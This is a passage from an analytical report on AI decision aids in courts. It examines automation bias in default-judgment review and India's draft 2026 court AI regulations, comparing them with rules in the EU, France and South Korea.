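The method needs a short list of requirements with fairly definite answers. It might suit parts of other cases, such as checking whether someone filed an appeal on time. It would be of little use for deciding which witness to believe or how long a sentence should be, which are the decisions where judges might most want a second opinion.

The file also contains only the plaintiff's side. The tool can find a contradiction between two of the debt buyer's documents, but it can't discover that the defendant paid years ago or was a victim of identity theft. The seven requirements don't cover whether the defendant ever received the court papers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on serving court papers, *Service of Process Accountability, Reform and Equity (SPARE) Act* (2025), describes growing concern about default judgments that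 follow faulty or fraudulent service. New rules take effect in January 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Litigators Must Get Ready for Process Serving Revamp* (2026).

In a contested appeal, the losing side has a reason to look for mistakes in anything the judge relied on. In a default judgment, the reviewer may be the only person who looks for them, so automation bias could do more harm than in a case with two active parties.

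Quotations reduce this risk only if reviewers know that a quotation doesn't show whether the rest of the file contradicts it. If a declaration on page 12 gives a last payment in 2022, but an account statement on page 40 suggests that payments stopped in 2018, a recommendation that accurately quotes page 12 may still be wrong. A reviewer who opens only the cited page will confirm the mistake. Much of the time saved comes from not searching the file, but a careful reader would find page 40 through that search.

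The students used the tool in a single four-hour session, including training. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely on it too much or too little over weeks or months, and they plan a year-long study with the court. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) reports that the team has new funding to pilot and evaluate the Default Assistant there. The study could record which pages reviewers open and include some files in which the tool failed to cite the decisive document. If reviewers found fewer of those documents in the twelfth month than in the first, they would still be checking the tool's recommendations but no longer searching the files for what it missed.

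## Court rules: India's draft ban on outcome prediction and the lines drawn elsewhere

India's Supreme Court has proposed rules under which a tool like the Default Assistant could probably win approval, but a model that predicts case outcomes could not. The court published its draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts on 3 June 2026. They would apply to the Supreme Court, the High Courts, and all lower courts and tribunals. The court's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) later moved the deadline for comments from 20 June to 15 July.

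Invented case law was a major reason for the draft. National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026) gives the example of a tax tribunal in Bengaluru that recalled an order in a dispute over 6.69 billion rupees after finding that it relied on judgments ChatGPT had made up. Most of the draft deals with tools for research, translation, transcription and case management. It covers outcome prediction in only part of one sentence and leaves much about it unspecified.

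In late November 2026, a Hindi article in the news outlet Jagran on how AI is changing Indian courts still described the rules as a draft. Once the rules are final, the Chief Justice of India would choose their starting date for the Supreme Court, and the chief justice of each High Court would choose it for the courts in its area. The ban on outcome prediction could therefore bind judges in one state years before those in another, and the university wants a limit of 24 months.

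### What the ban covers

Regulation 16(1) directs every court to look for AI tools that demonstrably reduce delays, improve access to justice or make administration more efficient, and it creates a presumption in favour of adopting them. It also prohibits tools that assist in court processes from replacing humans in decision-making or being "deployed for dispute-outcome prediction". The draft defines more than 30 terms but does not define "dispute-outcome prediction".

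The effect on a system like the ILDC models depends on who uses it and how:

| Use | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| A judge sees a predicted result in a pending case | Banned |
| A judge sees similar past cases | Allowed with approval |
| A judge sees a count of how those cases ended | Unclear |
| A judge receives a suggested ruling with reasons | Unclear |
| A lawyer estimates a client's chances | Not covered |
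| A court tests predictions that no judge sees | Probably allowed |
| A university trains a model on published judgments | Not covered |

The ban applies even if the judge is free to disagree with the prediction. Malik and colleagues offered ILDC as a basis for systems that help judges without replacing them, but the draft prohibits helping judges by predicting outcomes.

Tools that retrieve similar cases are harder to classify. Suppose a search tool finds the 20 past appeals most like the current one, and the courts dismissed 16 of them. The draft allows software to retrieve precedents, and a judge who reads the 20 judgments is doing ordinary legal research. But if the screen also displays "16 of 20 dismissed", the judge has something very close to an 80% prediction of dismissal. A court could avoid this by leaving out the count.

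A bigger question is whether the ban covers suggested rulings. Regulation 20 treats AI output on adjudicative or sentencing questions as "advisory only" and requires the judge to evaluate it independently. Under Regulation 26(2), a new Judicial Committee is to develop and deploy tools that "assist in adjudication". Both provisions imply that judges will receive AI output on matters they have to decide. Some of it would be uncontroversial, such as a list of the issues in dispute or a check that an appeal arrived on time. But a language model can also write a full opinion, as GPT-4o did for Posner and Saran, and its developer could argue that the model is recommending a result, not predicting one.

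On that reading, the draft rules would ban a bare percentage but allow a persuasive draft judgment, which might well influence a judge more. It makes more sense to read the ban as covering both, since each gives the judge a result for an undecided case. The final text should make this clear.

The ban on "deployed" systems may also miss judges who ask a public chatbot how a case should be decided. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R, in *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India’s Draft Regulations*, cite a UNESCO survey in which 44% of the judges who responded used ChatGPT or similar tools for work. They complain that the draft is unclear about tools outside the approved list. A judge who pasted a case file into a chatbot would probably break Regulation 48, which forbids sending sensitive judicial data to outside systems without written permission, but one who typed in a summary without names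 might not.

National Law University, Jodhpur has the opposite worry, that the ban is "overly broad" because it might stop courts from modelling delays and hearing schedules. The objection is fair, because a forecast that a trial will need 12 hearings does not predict who will win. But the university would limit the ban to predictions of "specific substantive liability or legal findings", which may be too narrow, because a four-year sentence or a grant of bail is arguably neither.

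The draft lets courts use software to help decide which cases to hear first. The software could presumably rank cases by age or urgency, but ranking appeals by their predicted chance of success would break the ban. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* quotes the advocate Eklavya Dwivedi, who thinks AI could make the listing of cases more transparent. Dwivedi also warns that the software would have only what lawyers put in their pleadings, which are often one-sided.

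### Risk scores and unexplained predictions

Regulation 20 contains bans that no authority may relax. One prohibits risk scoring in court for any purpose, including to assess flight risk, reoffending, bail eligibility or witness credibility. An Indian court therefore could not use the Public Safety Assessment or COMPAS.

This ban less clearly covers a model trained on the Hindi bail orders. The draft defines risk scoring as estimating the probability that a person will behave in a certain way, such as committing an offence. A bail prediction model estimates what the judge will do, so it does not fit the definition. But the ban expressly includes the "evaluation of bail eligibility", and a court could reasonably decide that predicting a bail order is a form of such evaluation.

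Another absolute ban covers opaque or unexplainable AI in any court process that may materially affect someone's rights or liberty. To count as explainable, a system must be able to set out its reasoning, the factors it considered and their weight in terms a person without technical knowledge can understand. The ILDC models would probably fail this test, because their explanation method picks out sentences that influenced the prediction but does not show how the model got from those sentences to a result.

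A strict reading of the explainability requirement would also rule out tools that the draft permits, such as those for translation. A mistranslated witness statement can cause someone to lose a case, and no current translation model can explain its choice of words in the way required. The university suggests requiring full explainability only for high-risk tools. For translation and similar uses, it would accept documented training data and evidence that the tool is reliable.

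### Whether a chief justice could lift the ban

The ban on outcome prediction is in Regulation 16, not among the absolute bans in Regulation 20. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R list "predictive adjudication" in their table of uses prohibited by Regulation 20, but that regulation does not contain the phrase.

The location matters because Regulation 56 allows "the Chief Justice" to relax or modify any provision, except the bans in Regulation 20, for a specific court, AI system or set of circumstances. The Chief Justice must record reasons, and the change must not violate the general principles in Chapter II of the draft.

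Regulation 16 is in Chapter II, whose title describes everything in it as general principles. The more natural reading is therefore that the ban on outcome prediction is one of those principles. On that reading, Regulation 56 would not permit a court to use a prediction system, because allowing it would violate that principle.

A court that wanted a pilot project could still argue that the ban can be lifted. The heading of Regulation 16 names the presumption in favour of adopting AI as the principle, and the ban is an exception to it, so lifting the ban would extend the principle rather than violate it. The draft also lists the provisions that nobody may relax, and the ban is not among them. This argument is weaker than the opposing one but not absurd, and a chief justice who accepted it would only have to inform the Apex Body, the proposed national regulator, within two weeks of making the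 change. The university wants chief justices to consult that body beforehand in high-risk matters.

The location also affects enforcement. Officials must report breaches of Regulation 20 to the court's AI Committee, and a party harmed by a breach can apply to the court for a remedy. Neither rule covers breaches of Regulation 16. An appellant who learned that a judge had consulted a prediction would have to use a general legal remedy such as an appeal, or show that consulting the prediction also broke an absolute ban, perhaps because the prediction could not be explained.

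Moving the ban to Regulation 20 would solve all of these problems. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R instead want the court to revoke Regulation 16 entirely, because it presumes that courts should adopt AI, without evidence that AI improves judicial outcomes. Their objection about the evidence is fair, but revoking the regulation would also remove the draft's only express ban on outcome prediction.

### Lawyers may predict, but what may they file?

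The draft governs the use of AI in the functions of courts, so it does not cover a lawyer who uses an ILDC-type model to decide whether an appeal is worth bringing. This is consistent with the ILDC paper's ethics statement, which mainly concerns such users, but it also means the draft does not protect a client who gives up a good case because of a wrong prediction.

Regulation 43(3) requires parties and lawyers to disclose any use of AI in preparing or submitting a document, pleading or evidence. This duty does not cover advice to a client, but it would probably apply if a lawyer used a prediction model to test ten versions of an argument and filed the one with the best score.

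A prediction might also reach the judge through a lawyer. Suppose a party files a report in which a model estimates that its appeal has an 82% chance of success. The party could argue that Regulation 16 doesn't apply, because it restricts tools that assist in court processes and the court has not deployed one. Regulation 20 forbids submitting AI output as an independent source of evidence without full disclosure, which implies that a party may submit it with disclosure. The judge would then see the figure, despite having no legal reason to give it any weight.

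Prosecutors could use the same route, and those in Shanghai already give judges AI-assisted sentencing recommendations. National Law University, Jodhpur wants the rules to cover AI material, including predictive risk reports, that prosecutors and private lawyers submit. That change would do more to keep predictions away from judges than the disclosure rule does.

The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association wants the rule requiring lawyers to disclose AI use removed, according to Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers*. It called the rule unjustified because advocates already answer personally for everything they file, and argued that disclosure could prejudice litigants and influence the judge. It would prefer lawyers to certify that they have checked every citation themselves, which is a more direct remedy for invented case law. The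 Supreme Court Observer adds that the draft leaves unclear whether lawyers must disclose everyday features such as grammar suggestions.

### Testing without letting judges see the results

University researchers could keep building datasets from published judgments, because that is not a court function. But they would need a court's cooperation to get the pending case files that a real forecasting test requires. Using personal data from those files to train or test a model in a court process would need prior approval.

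Regulation 36 allows "controlled environment testing" of a system before deployment, provided that nobody uses the output in an actual decision. A court could therefore run its own version of the test suggested earlier for British employment tribunals, in which judges see no predictions until the case is over. This would probably be lawful because Regulation 16 bans only deployment, but an authority might refuse to test a tool that it could never deploy.

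The same rule would prevent an Indian version of the Dane County trial, in which the judge saw scores in real cases. Bhupatiraju and colleagues wanted randomised trials of a system that shows judges predictions of their own decisions. Under the draft, researchers could run such a trial only with invented or closed cases. That would protect people whose cases are pending, but Indian courts would not learn how judges respond to predictions under normal work pressure.

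### A human in the loop who may skip the check

The draft defines "human in the loop" as a process in which people must review, supervise and verify a system's output, and a human keeps final authority and responsibility. Officials may accept, modify or reject any recommendation. They cannot avoid blame for a clearly wrong decision by pointing to the software or its opacity.

This makes clear who is responsible, but it doesn't ensure careful review. A judge who agrees with every suggestion after a ten-second look would satisfy the requirement on final authority. Regulation 8(3) requires "reasonable care" to check that an output is accurate, but the draft gives little guidance on what that involves. It doesn't mention automation bias, a risk the Advocates-on-Record Association raised in its comments, or require judges to form a provisional view before they see the output.

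Regulation 8(3) also lets the responsible officer skip verification if the officer records the reasons in writing. That is hard to reconcile with a definition that makes verification mandatory. National Law University, Jodhpur wants to limit this exception to clerical tasks that officials have certified in advance. The university also wants to require any order that relies on AI output to show that the judge independently considered the law and facts.

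Regulation 16(2) requires written reasons for restricting or refusing to permit the use of an AI tool. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R read this as a burden on any judicial officer who prefers to work without one, but the words "refusal to permit" more naturally describe an authority that turns down a tool than a judge who ignores it. If their reading were right, judges would have to justify declining help, which is one way a tool meant to assist judges comes to displace them. China's 2022 opinions are clearer, since they allow users to decline AI assistance at any time.

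India's draft protects judges from supervision by software better than the Chinese rules do. Regulation 20 bans using AI to monitor judicial officers continuously unless a law specifically authorises it, and also bans any use that may compromise the independence of judicial decisions. A system that warned a court president about an unusual draft sentence would probably break both bans.

### Bias duties that depend on someone measuring it

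Regulation 6 forbids any system that "perpetuates, amplifies, or introduces bias" on grounds including religion, caste, gender, language and economic status. Because the rule covers perpetuating bias, a model that faithfully copied a prejudiced court would break it even though its equalised odds gap would be zero.

It is hard to tell when a system has broken this rule, because the draft does not say how large a difference between groups is acceptable, or whether to compare error rates, favourable results or something else. Suppose a tool that checks new filings for defects makes mistakes in 4.0% of files from Hindu litigants and 4.5% of files from Muslim litigants. That difference would be within the two-percentage-point margin that Worledge and colleagues chose for the Default Assistant, but another auditor could treat any difference as a violation.

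Regulation 14 bans systems trained on "demonstrably biased" datasets. This may discourage people from looking for bias, because a dataset that nobody has tested is not demonstrably biased. ILDC would pass, since its makers reported no comparison between groups. Regulation 35 partly corrects this by requiring an assessment before approval, which must cover the quality and representativeness of the training data and the risk of bias. The approving authority would have six months after the rules take effect to prescribe the assessment's format. How well the assessment reveals bias will depend largely on whether that format includes results by group.

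National Law University, Jodhpur thinks the ban on biased data could exclude nearly all large language models, because their developers cannot trace every source in a huge collection of web text. The university would apply the strict rule only to data that courts collect or curate for their own systems. That is practical, but it would exempt a likely source of bias, since some of the biases that Hu and colleagues found probably came from text other than court records.

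Regulation 38 requires audits at least once a year after a system is approved. Courts must conduct them in-house and may not share source code, algorithms or datasets with any outside party for an audit elsewhere. The court would be checking a system that it chose and uses. The university proposes a sensible compromise, in which vetted outside auditors test how a system behaves without seeing its code. Auditors could run a name-swapping test with that level of access.

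Yearly audits may also be too infrequent. The university notes that companies can update cloud-based models every week, so the system in use may soon differ from the one the court approved. It would suspend approval after any material update until the court had reassessed the system. SFLC.in's *Comments on the draft ‘Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence’* (2026), from an Indian digital-rights group, likewise criticises the lack of specific rules for reviewing updates and asks for independent oversight.

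### Irreversible anonymisation of a public record

The draft defines anonymisation as irreversibly changing or removing personal information so that nobody can identify the person, directly or indirectly. It mentions names, identification numbers, location data and any other factor specific to the person's identity. This is much stricter than the method used for ILDC and the Hindi bail corpus, which was to search for names and remove or replace them.

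Masked copies of published judgments can rarely meet this standard because, as with the Strasbourg cases, searching for one distinctive sentence finds the original. To prevent this, developers would have to rewrite the facts so that no sentence matched, or reduce each case to a few general features. Girhepuje and colleagues reduced bail cases to seven features and lost much of the information a judge would need.

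Regulation 48(4) requires courts to anonymise personal data before using it to train, test or refine a system, but only as far as this is technically feasible without making the data less useful for its purpose. A developer could argue that a legal model needs the facts of a case and keep nearly all of them. The resulting dataset might be reasonable for research, but it would not meet the draft's own definition of anonymised.

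Irreversible anonymisation would also conflict with the bias duties, because auditors need to know which group each litigant belongs to. A court could keep that information in a separate table, but someone with access to the table could then reverse the anonymisation. The draft should explicitly allow this arrangement, with strict limits on access, because otherwise thorough anonymisation would make it harder for courts to show that their tools are fair.

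### Europe regulates what India would ban

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk any system meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. A model that predicts the result of a pending appeal for the judge would almost certainly be in this category. The Act does not ban such models, and the Supreme Court Observer contrasts this approach with India's outright bans.

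Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 14 requires that those people be able to disregard or override the system's output and remain aware of automation bias. The Act's preamble states that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision. The Act also permits developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. This avoids the conflict between audits and anonymisation in the Indian draft.

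The category covers only systems used by courts or on their behalf, so a law firm's prediction tool is outside it, as in India. It also excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that anonymises judgments. Article 6 exempts systems that detect departures from earlier decision-making patterns and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A consistency check that looks for unusual sentences in closed cases might qualify, but a warning shown to a judge who is still drafting would not, because there is no completed assessment.

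European courts can adopt court tools without meeting the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027. According to The National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties to that date for systems in the Annex III categories, which include courts. Data protection law and national rules on judging still apply in the meantime.

The Act is also more permissive on risk scores than India's draft. It bans predictions that a person will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits, but it does not ban systems that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to criminal activity.

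### France protects judges from being predicted

Article 33 of France's justice reform law of 23 March 2019 forbids reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Violations can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The same article requires courts to remove the names of parties and other private individuals before publishing judgments.

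The French law allows companies to predict outcomes, such as how much compensation courts award for a broken leg, as long as they do not use judges' names to show who is generous. When a court decision involves assessing someone's behaviour, France's data protection law leaves that assessment to the judge. The court cannot base the decision on automated processing meant to evaluate the person's personality.

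Regulation 20 of India's draft bans predicting the future conduct of parties, accused persons, witnesses and lawyers, but not judges. An Indian law firm could therefore analyse how often a named judge grants bail and sell the results, which would be a crime in France. The French rule shields judges from pressure and from litigants who shop for a favourable court, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to discover when a judge treats a minority more harshly than colleagues do.

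India's draft would rule out the system that Bhupatiraju and colleagues proposed because the system predicts the outcome of a case. French law would also rule it out, because it uses a judge's identity to predict that judge's decisions.

### South Korea plans what India forbids

The AI roadmap that the Supreme Court of Korea adopted in December 2025 includes improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending, as Choi and Oh reported. India's draft, by contrast, would absolutely prohibit using AI to assess the risk of reoffending. It would allow AI output on sentencing only as advice, and Regulation 16 would ban a tool that predicted the sentence itself.

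The roadmap is a development plan, so the limits on a Korean judge's use of such tools come from other laws. The constitution requires judges to decide independently, according to their conscience and the law. Under the Court Organization Act, judges must respect Korea's official sentencing guidelines but are not bound by them, and they must explain any departure in the written judgment.

That arrangement is more open than the Chinese deviation warnings, because the parties can read the explanation and challenge it on appeal. But it could give software more influence than the roadmap proposes. Suppose courts built a system that turned the guidelines into one suggested sentence, say 26 months where the guidelines allow 18 to 36. A judge who preferred 20 months would still be within the guidelines and would owe no special explanation. Korea would need to make that rule explicit before introducing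 the tool, or judges might start to think they have to justify any sentence other than 26 months.
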